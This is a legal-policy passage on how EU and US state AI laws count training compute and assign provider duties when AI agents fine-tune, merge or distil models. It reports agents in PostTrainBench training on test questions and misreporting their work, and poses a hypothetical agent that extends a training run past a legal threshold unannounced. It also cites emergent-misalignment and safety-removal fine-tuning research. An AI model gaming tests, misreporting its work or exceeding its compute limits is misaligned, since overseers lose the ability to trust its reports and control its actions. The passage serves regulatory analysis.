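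The modifier often does not know how much computation went into training the original model. If it cannot be expected to know and cannot estimate the amount, the Commission uses a third of a fixed number instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The second figure can be very strict. For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. A modifier who knows these numbers can add 5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold for modifications, while one who can't find or estimate them reaches the fallback threshold after about 80 billion. Makers of open models often publish both numbers, and an agent can look them up and do the calculation in seconds, so its deployer will seldom have a good excuse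 for not knowing them, though the excuse is better with closed models.

The fallback figures would also change if the Commission changed the numbers they derive from. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the systemic-risk threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

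All of this assumes that the customer modified the model. If the customer's agent orders the fine-tuning through the maker's API, the maker may count as the modifier because it controls the weights. The lifecycle rule would then apply, and no amount of training would create a new provider. A customer could order 5 trillion tokens of training through the API without becoming a provider, though it would become one if it downloaded the same weights and ran the same job on rented processors.

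### Five modifiers in a row

Suppose the 400-billion-weight model passes through five unrelated companies. Each company has an agent train it on another 2.5 trillion tokens, which adds 20% of the original compute, and then uploads the result for the next company. By the end, the model has had 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, half of it from its original maker.

By the indicative test, the original maker remains the only provider, because none of the five companies reaches a third under either measure. Each company added 20% relative to the first model. Relative to the version it received, the first company added 20%, the second about 17% and the last about 11%.

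This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasoning. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. The original provider is no better able to foresee the effect of five modifications that together involve as much training as it did itself.

The Commission has some discretion, because the one-third threshold is only an indication. If the third company's training gave the model a dangerous new ability, the Commission could call that change significant and treat the company as a provider. It would be harder for the Commission to deal with a series of small changes that together make the final model very different from the first.

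The case is easier when the same company takes all five steps. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises downstream companies to continuously track their changes, in case these add up to a new model. This advice is especially relevant to agents, which may run many small training jobs that nobody thinks of as one project. If a single customer's agents had done all five rounds from five different accounts, the customer would have added 100% and would be the provider.

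The April draft also partly addressed chains of separate companies. Hacker and Holweg explain that a modifier could have become a provider if its computation, added to the original model's, first took the total past 10²⁵ FLOP. They approve because this would stop developers from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting the work among several firms. The July guidelines have no such provision in their section on modifiers. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the first modifier adds 20%, the total passes 10²⁵, but the modifier is well short of the one-third threshold and the original maker may not know this has happened.

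Merging produces the same problem faster, since averaging two models' weights takes almost no computation. If only the averaging counts as the modification, whoever deployed the agent has used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. If the training behind the second set of weights also counts, and the two models are of similar size, the figure is about 100%. The Commission includes the training compute for both models when it calculates a merged model's cumulative compute, which favours counting it here too, but its examples of providers do not include anyone who merges models.

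### Is a distilled student a new model?

Distillation doesn't change the teacher's weights, so if the student starts from random weights, it is hard to see what has been modified. The choice is then whether to call the student a new model or a later stage of the teacher.

When an outsider distils a model, the student is a new model. The lifecycle rule does not apply to outsiders, and the one-third test does not apply because no existing model has been modified. Hacker and Holweg reach the same conclusion, and add that if DeepSeek did distil some of its models from OpenAI's, those are clearly new models even if they behave much like their teachers. The outsider has the full duties of a provider if the student is a general-purpose model and the outsider places it on the EU market.

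When the original provider distils its own model, the student could plausibly count as the same model or as a new one. The Commission gives as one reason for understanding "model" broadly that techniques such as distillation make it hard to separate one model from the next. Its annex on compute also mentions the possibility that a distillation parent "coincides with the concerned model", which makes sense only if parent and student can be one model. But a student that starts from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens has had its own large pre-training run, which is where the Commission says a model's lifecycle begins. The case for a new model is probably stronger when the student starts from random weights, and the case for the same model when it inherits some of the parent's weights.

 

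The company is the provider whether or not the student is a new model, but its duties differ. If the student belongs to the same model as a teacher with systemic risk, the systemic-risk duties also cover the student. If the student is a new model, the company need not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. A small student may then fall below the systemic-risk threshold, which gives companies a reason to call their distilled models new.

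A student that starts from a third company's base model is a modification of that model, so the starting point can determine whether the company training the student is a provider. Suppose a company's agent trains a student with 8 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens of a teacher's output, which takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the student starts from random weights, its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP, which is a sign of a general-purpose model, and the company is probably a provider with full duties. If the student instead starts from an existing base model of the same size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the agent has added only 20% to the base model's training compute, and the company is not a provider, even though this student may well be more capable than the first.

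Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list fine-tuning and distillation among the loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds. Hacker and Holweg propose that when a model below 10²³ FLOP is distilled from one above a threshold, it should be presumed to have inherited that model's capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is compatible with the guidelines, under which a model below 10²³ FLOP can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

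The table compares work done by the original provider's agent with the same work done by another company's agent. The other company downloads the weights or, for the student model, uses the teacher's outputs. The table assumes that the company releases the result in the EU.

| Work on the 400-billion-weight model | Original provider's agent | Another company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens (0.8%) | Same model, same provider | No new provider, unless the change is significant for another reason |
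| Further training on 5 trillion tokens (40%) | Same model, same provider | The other company becomes provider of the modified model |
| General-purpose student from random weights | Arguably a new model, same provider | New model, and the other company is its provider |

### Small changes with large effects

The main criticism of the one-third test is that a very small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model expressed hostility to humans, gave harmful advice or was otherwise misaligned in about 20% of its answers. The original model gave no such answers. A version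 of the study in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% for some models.

If each example were 500 tokens long, the dataset would total 3 million tokens. For the 400-billion-weight model, an agent would need well over a million times as much data to reach the one-third compute threshold. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests to say it was for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The amount of training was about the same in both cases, so no compute threshold, however low, could have separated the harmful fine-tune from the harmless one.

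Later experiments needed even less. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, and in a larger model by training only a very small set of added weights. In February 2026, Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported that reinforcement learning with a single harmful prompt undid the safety training of 15 open models.

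These results do not show that every small fine-tune is dangerous. Systemic risk in the Act concerns large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, so a model that gives hostile answers in a chat does not necessarily pose one. Removing safety training is more worrying, because it can expose dangerous abilities that a capable model already has. An agent could do this by accident if it was told to raise a test score and the model's refusals were lowering it.

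The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but one that providers can estimate fairly easily, and it wants conditions that the many companies involved can check without much effort. In its answers to common questions about the guidelines, it adds that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. A firm that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' emails would gain little from having to work out whether it is a provider, and supervising it would be of little use to the AI Office.

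This argument is convincing for documentation and copyright, because a modifier that uses a third of the original compute has normally added a lot of data, and the public has an interest in knowing what that data was. It is much less convincing for systemic risk, because the experiments show that the content of the data can matter more than the amount.

The Commission's texts also differ in emphasis. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the change is significant, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* accordingly treats one third as a rule of thumb. But in its answers to questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. A company that had stripped the safety training from a frontier model with a tiny fine-tune would rely on those answers to argue that it was not a provider. The AI Office would have the stronger argument, because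 the guidelines' reference to systemic risk would otherwise have no effect below the threshold.

Measuring behaviour directly would avoid the proxy. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined this approach, which compares either the capability profiles of the original and modified models or their answers to individual questions. It found that setting a threshold is difficult with this approach too, and called for experiments on how well measures such as compute and data predict changes in behaviour.

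### How Article 25 treats high-risk systems

For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act already has a test that does not depend on compute. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

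A company can also become a provider without any training, by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the insurer bought its letter-sorting system from a vendor and its agent reconfigured it to assess applicants for life insurance, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had expressly ruled out high-risk uses. The high-risk duties do not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

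Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, examines how this test applies to systems that keep changing. In one example, a retailer uses a system to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system every year on recent applications, or if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial, so much depends on how broadly it described future changes in the first assessment.

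Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. But he also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. He recognizes that this would raise compliance costs. Reassessment could also help with the chain of five modifiers, but the law would first have to specify which of the five carries it out.

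Another problem with applying Article 25 to agents, Schnurr points out, is that its rule on changed purposes assumes a person chose the new purpose, while an agent connected to a company's systems may begin doing high-risk tasks that nobody assigned to it. He asks the AI Office for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company that runs it.

### Combining compute with a scan of consequences

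Article 25 does not cover general-purpose models, but Hacker and Holweg would apply its logic to them by analogy. As support, they cite one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory statements that precede its articles) that refers to the duties of those who modify or fine-tune a model. Their test keeps the one-third threshold and adds what they call consequence scanning, a simplified form of a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or the scan revealed major new risks.

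Under this test, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally create no new provider, however many small firms did it. Fine-tuning on hate speech or changing a few weights to disable a model's refusals would create one. Any significant new risk would bring the ordinary duties of a model provider, but the heavier duties would apply only if the systemic risk changed.

The test would catch the dangerous small fine-tunes that the Commission's threshold misses, but it has weaknesses. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline, so it would be harder to say what counts as a new risk than it is under Article 25. The modifier would carry out the scan and would have an interest in finding no new risks. The scan also depends on predicting the effects of the training, which would have been hard in the insecure-code experiment.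 Someone who looked through those 6,000 examples would have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but probably not that it would become hostile to humans.

Tests of the finished model would be better evidence than a review of the data. Hacker and Holweg themselves expect such evidence for heavier forms of post-training, and tests are becoming cheaper because agents can run them. A deployer should not leave the testing entirely to the agent that did the training, because some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions. The deployer would also need a record of the data the agent used and an unmodified copy of the base model. It could then put the same questions to both versions to find out whether a fault came from the original maker or from its own agent's work.

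## Which computation counts towards the thresholds?

The amount of computation used to train a model determines whether it falls under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the EU's stricter rules on systemic risk, or the US state laws. When an agent trains a model, much of the computation is used outside the final training run, for example on trial runs or on having another model write text for the new model to learn from. A company near a threshold needs to know how much of that other computation it must count.

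### The thresholds and how to estimate compute

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The 10²³ figure still applied in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. California's and New York's laws on frontier models apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

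The Commission based the lowest threshold on eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, whose training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It raised the threshold after its public consultation because it had decided that the Act should not cover the kind of model that academic groups and nonprofits had trained purely for research, several of which were in its earlier sample. The threshold is only a guide. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

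"Training compute" means something different for each EU threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, it covers only operations that contribute directly to changing the model's weights. For the 10²⁵ threshold, used to decide whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount, which includes much more. If an agent has another model write an enormous private dataset for a small student, the company has to count the compute used to write it only towards the 10²⁵ threshold.

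Besides the formula C ≈ 6PD, which uses the numbers of weights and training tokens, the Commission accepts an estimate from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H a chip's theoretical peak speed and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips actually reached. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia processor. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to

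200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The hardware method suits a customer whose agent rents processors, because the cloud bill shows how many hours they ran and nobody has to know how the model is built. But the bill also includes evaluations and abandoned runs, so somebody has to separate the training hours from the rest.

The company should report an estimate that, in its best judgement, is off by no more than 30% of the reported figure, and it should document its assumptions. Operations on low-precision numbers count the same as others, even though they cost less to run.

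### What the Commission counts

A company should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities towards the 10²⁵ threshold. This includes every operation used directly to change the weights, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible also counts, including computation for samples the company discards. If a model writes 100 examples and the company trains on the best ten, the company must count the computation for all 100. Computation for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts too, since those attempts are also private text produced for training.

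If a company merges models, or starts training from existing weights, the computation that produced those weights counts too. If an agent averaged two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the merged model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. But merging works best on two models fine-tuned from the same base, and adding their totals would count the base's training twice. It would make sense to count it only once, though the Commission does not address this.

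The Commission also gives examples of computation that a company need not count:

- writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)
- training the teacher, when the model is a distilled student
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
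- repeating intermediate calculations to save memory
- research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans"

The rule on teachers can conflict with the rule on existing weights. Companies sometimes make a student by cutting parts out of the teacher and then training what remains on the teacher's outputs. The rule on teachers exempts the computation used to train the teacher, but the rule on existing weights counts it because the student inherited some of the teacher's weights. Counting it is the safer reading, since the exemption makes most sense for a student that was trained on its teacher's outputs but inherited none of its weights.

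A company needs to know what the agent did to estimate the computation correctly. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* submitted a model that its makers had already tuned, and a company that trusted such an agent's account would leave that tuning out of its estimate.

### A distilled model just below the threshold

Suppose a company's agent trains a student with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, starting from random weights:

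6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A teacher writes the training text. The teacher uses 200 billion weights for each token, which are called its active weights because many large models use only some of their weights at a time. Writing a token takes only about two operations per active weight, because the teacher's own weights don't need adjusting. The teacher writes 20 trillion tokens, and the agent keeps the better half:

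2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total is 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold for systemic risk. If the teacher generates 25 trillion tokens, the total is 1.18 × 10²⁵, and the Act presumes that the student has systemic risk. The student is the same size and is trained on the same amount of text in both cases, but the agent selects the text more strictly in the second. That should make the student somewhat better, so the Commission has a reason to count the discarded tokens.

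| What the teacher writes | Student's training | Teacher's writing | Total that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens, kept private | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 25 trillion tokens, kept private | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.18 × 10²⁵ |
| 25 trillion tokens, published | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

With a 30% margin of error, an honest estimate of 9.8 × 10²⁴ could mean a true figure of almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. The margin matters even more if the teacher belongs to another firm and the agent uses it through an API, because the agent then has a count of the tokens it bought but usually has no figure for how many weights the teacher used to generate each one.

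Publishing the data removes more than four-fifths of the total. The Commission exempts published synthetic text because it may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet. This is a good reason to exempt someone else who collects the text later, but a poor one to exempt the company that produced it and knows how much compute it took. Read literally, the rule may not require the company to publish the rejected tokens, because discarded samples count only if the training data is private. The main deterrent to publishing is that it would give competitors 10 trillion tokens of the teacher's output, though a company that already releases its models openly may not mind.

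The teacher's training does not count in any of these cases. Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as training the student. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives student models as an example of what the threshold could miss, since they can acquire many of a teacher's capabilities with far less compute. The exemption has some justification, because one teacher may have hundreds of students and most of their makers could not find out how much compute the teacher's training took. But it also covers an AI company that distills its own model and knows the figure exactly.

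### When an agent learns the lessons

The exclusion for human learning covers exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the company discards. It fits an engineer who tests ideas on small models, thinks about the results and writes a better training script.

Now suppose that an agent does this for the student above. It trains 200 trial models, each with 3 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each, and uses the results to choose the mix of data and the training settings:

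200 × 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the trial runs count, the company's total rises from 9.8 × 10²⁴ to about 1.09 × 10²⁵, and the student passes the threshold.

On a literal reading, the agent's trials count towards the thresholds. An agent is not a human, so the exclusion doesn't apply and the general rule does. One of the Act's recitals supports this reading. It includes methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and that was the agent's only purpose in running the trials.

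The argument against counting an agent's research is that the Commission probably excluded research because a lesson from it can improve many models and isn't specific to any one of them. The same is true of a technique that an agent discovers. Counting the agent's research would also mean that two companies could train identical models in identical ways but report different totals because only one had automated its research.

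The exclusion covers only compute that helps *solely* through what humans learn. If the agent has already put its findings into the training script, having an engineer read the agent's summary before the final run would not bring the compute within the exclusion. The engineer would learn the findings too, but that adds nothing to the model.

A better test would be whether the experiments were for a particular model. The 200 trials would then count towards the student's total, while an agent's general research on training methods would not count towards any model's. Whether a person or an agent had learnt from the work would make no difference. The Commission could adopt this test fairly easily, since it expects its list of exclusions to change as technology evolves. Until it adopts the test, a company this close to the threshold would be unwise to leave the trials out.

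Computation used for purely diagnostic evaluations does not count towards the thresholds. But an agent that trains a model, checks its score and tries again is using the evaluation to improve the model, so the evaluation computation arguably counts, although it is usually small.

The agent's own computation adds little to the student's total. If an agent with 200 billion active weights reads and writes 10 billion tokens while planning, coding and checking logs, it uses about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.04% of that total. If the company later trains a model on the records of this work, as in *RSI-Dojo*, the records become synthetic data, and the computation used to generate them counts towards that model's total.

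### What California and New York count

California's counting rule is much shorter. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, model merging or failed experiments. The list may not be complete, because the law only specifies what the total "shall include". But "trained using a quantity of computing power" most naturally refers to the training itself, so a court would probably not count the computing power used to generate synthetic data.

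The law is clearer when a customer's agent fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model. The resulting model may well be a frontier model, because the original training counts. But the original maker's computation does not make the customer a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the customer has used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

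An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

New York briefly had a rule for distillation. The version of the bill that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million (New York State Senate). The original bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities (New York State Senate).

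Suppose the 30-billion-weight student had learnt from a teacher above those limits. At 50% utilisation and an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, training the student would cost about $2 million, too little to trigger the clause. Including the cost of generating the teacher's 20 trillion tokens would bring the total to about $11 million. Whether the clause applied would therefore have depended largely on whether the state counted the cost of generating the data. The Commission answers the same question for the EU.

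Law firms' summaries conflict on whether the clause survived. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* includes it, as does the National Law Review, which presents it as part of the amended law. Davis Wright Tremaine describes only the 10²⁶ threshold.

The statute's text shows that Davis Wright Tremaine is right. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article that the December law had created and replaced it with a new one. The new definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause or cost test, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same definition. A&O Shearman described the law as first signed. The National Law Review wrote before the amendment passed and seems to have combined the expected changes with the old definition.

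New York now uses California's counting rule almost word for word. The student in the example would need more than fifty times as much training compute to become a frontier model in either state, however capable its teacher was. The governor had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Aligning the two states' laws makes compliance simpler, but it also removed the only one of these rules that treated distillation from a frontier model as a reason to regulate the student.

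### How well compute tracks capability

The case for compute thresholds is largely practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that companies can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, regulators rely on companies' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them or of finding undisclosed training runs.

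Training computation also correlates imperfectly with capability, even in the Commission's own sample. The model with 600 million weights and 36 trillion training tokens is above the 10²³ threshold, while one with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens is below it, although the second is probably more capable.

Over time, developers also learn to get more from the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies models that match the capabilities of earlier ones with less training compute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers at the frontier have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those training small models have gained far less. If this is right, the frontier's rate of progress is too high to apply to the small training runs near the 10²³ threshold.

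*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that past progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests that an AI system trying to improve itself with a fixed amount of compute might find algorithms that get more out of small runs. Many customers' agents will work under a similar limit. Distillation is a more immediate problem, because a small student model can benefit from techniques that work only at its teacher's scale. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that distillation "decouples deployment capabilities from the original training run".

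A model's capability also depends on how much computation it uses when it runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, because a model can reason for longer, try a problem many times or work inside an agent's software. In his example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that does much more work per question. The figures are illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, the second model could be well below every systemic-risk and frontier threshold. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how companies run their models.

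*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. This would better indicate what a model can do, but it is awkward as a legal threshold. The person using the model often decides how long it works on a question, so the maker cannot know this sum before release, and a deployer could push a model over the threshold by changing a setting.

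Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between computation and capability. The EU and the two states count the computation it uses, but an operation used to practise coding problems with checkable answers may add much more to a model's coding ability than one used to train on more web text. Two models with the same total can therefore have very different strengths. CERRE (2025) criticises the thresholds for reducing such differences to a single dimension, which it considers a significant departure from technological neutrality.

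The thresholds can also cover too many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a model at the frontier today would have a sixteenth of the frontier's compute in two years. Slaughter and May warn that so many models could pass 10²⁵ that enforcement becomes difficult. The Act partly addresses this by letting a provider argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise over time. The Commission can also change the threshold, and its *General FAQ* says it must do so when technology requires it.

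For now, the Commission considers compute the most suitable criterion available, partly because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. Benchmarks may supplement it later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends reviewing the thresholds at regular intervals with the help of expert groups. Such reviews would deal with slow changes in the technology, but not with two models that have the same compute and very different capabilities.

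For those cases, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if the model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This would work well for a well-known distilled model that performs as well as its teacher. It would work less well when agents train many obscure students, because the Commission or the panel would first have to notice the dangerous one. The additional duties also begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and by then people may have downloaded the weights. The Commission also cannot designate a model that is not general-purpose. As Slaughter and May point out, a specialised model that finds security flaws in critical software could be very dangerous and still escape the systemic-risk rules.

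## Who must notify whom, and when does the clock start?

A provider whose model passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the US state laws, companies report later, when they release a model or discover that something has gone badly wrong. Both approaches rely on somebody at the company knowing what is happening, but an agent can extend a training run or break into another firm's servers without telling anyone.

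### The duties and their deadlines

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk notice (Article 52) | The model meets the threshold, or it becomes known that it will | European Commission | Without delay, and within two weeks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU serious-incident report (Article 55) | A serious incident with a systemic-risk model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | The same |
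| California transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at deployment | $1 million per violation |
| California internal-use summary | A large developer has assessed catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same |
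| California incident report | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| New York incident report | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and also the police or a safety agency if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, and 24 hours for the police or safety agency | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
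| New York disclosure statement (registration) | Being a large frontier developer | The same new office | Every two years and at a change of ownership | $1,000 a day |

The state penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York also requires transparency reports and internal-use summaries much like California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois requires incident reports too, and from 2028 large developers there must have an annual independent audit.

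None of the three states requires a company to report a training run while it is under way. At the federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report planned and ongoing training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised its rule. China's main filing duty comes from its 2023 measures on generative AI, which require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from public services that could sway public opinion, so a model that a company keeps to itself needs neither.

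### A rule that assumes planning

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text of the provision, the EU's two-week period starts on the day the model meets the requirement or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The earlier date must count. Companies can only learn that a model will cross the threshold before it does, so if they could wait for the later date, the second trigger would never matter.

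According to one of the Act's recitals, the second trigger exists because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks start then, so the provider may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. If it is lower, the provider should closely monitor its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's lifecycle. The notice must state the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

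This is a fair description of how companies have trained large models. A company that wants 10,000 processors for a month arranges them well ahead, and somebody approves the spending. But an agent with access to a cluster the company already controls can keep a run going without asking for more money. It can also have a teacher model write more synthetic data than planned, and the computation this uses counts towards the total if the data stays private. And if the agent merges two finished models, the total may pass the threshold within minutes, leaving almost no time for anyone to know in advance that it would.

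A company can make the assumption true again by setting a compute limit that the agent cannot raise. To cover merging, it would also need a record of the compute used to train every set of weights the agent can access.

### An agent that extends the run

Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day,

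so a run that starts on 9 February should finish on 7 March. An agent supervises it. On 1 March, the agent sees that the model is still improving and extends the run far enough that it will cross 10²⁵. It crosses on 10 March. Staff notice on 20 March, by which time the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵.

If the agent's knowledge counts as the company's, the company knew on 1 March that the model would cross the threshold, and the notice is due by 15 March. If it doesn't, the notice is due by 24 March, two weeks after the crossing. The staff's discovery on 20 March does not start a new two-week period, because the first trigger is the crossing itself, regardless of who knew about it. The staff therefore have four days left to notify, or fewer if "without delay" requires them to act sooner.

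The systemic-risk duties also apply as soon as the model meets the condition. If the Act covers a model still in training, the company had a duty for ten days to assess and reduce risks that none of its staff knew it had to consider.

With its notice, the company could argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. The argument might well succeed, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it by about a third. Strong safeguards would not help, since the Commission does not accept them as a reason to leave a model out of the class. The duties continue while the Commission decides.

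### Does the company know what its agent knows?

The closest precedents concern employees and simple programs. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council considered a duty much like Article 52's. New Zealand law required anyone who acquired 5% of a listed company to give notice as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they had. An investment manager bought such a stake with his employer's money without the board's knowledge. The court treated the manager's knowledge as the company's because the law was meant to ensure fast disclosure, and any other answer would have encouraged boards to pay as little attention as possible to their managers.

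In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company for an infringement without showing that its managers knew about it.

The same reasoning supports 15 March. The agent was doing a training engineer's job, and if an engineer had extended the run on 1 March, few would doubt that the company knew that day. It would be odd if a company gained nine days by replacing the engineer with an agent, especially under a rule meant to give the Commission early warning.

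However, these cases are about people, and an AI agent that is legally only a tool has no knowledge to pass on to its owner. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when writing it. Under that approach, the company knew only what its engineers knew when they set the agent to work. But the court relied on the program being deterministic, and an agent that decides for itself to extend a run is much less predictable.

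Data protection law offers another comparison. A company has 72 hours to report a data breach after becoming "aware" of it, which the European Data Protection Board interprets in its guidance as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred. An unread log entry does not give anyone that certainty. But the Board also expects companies to have the means to detect breaches promptly, so they cannot use their failure to look as an excuse.

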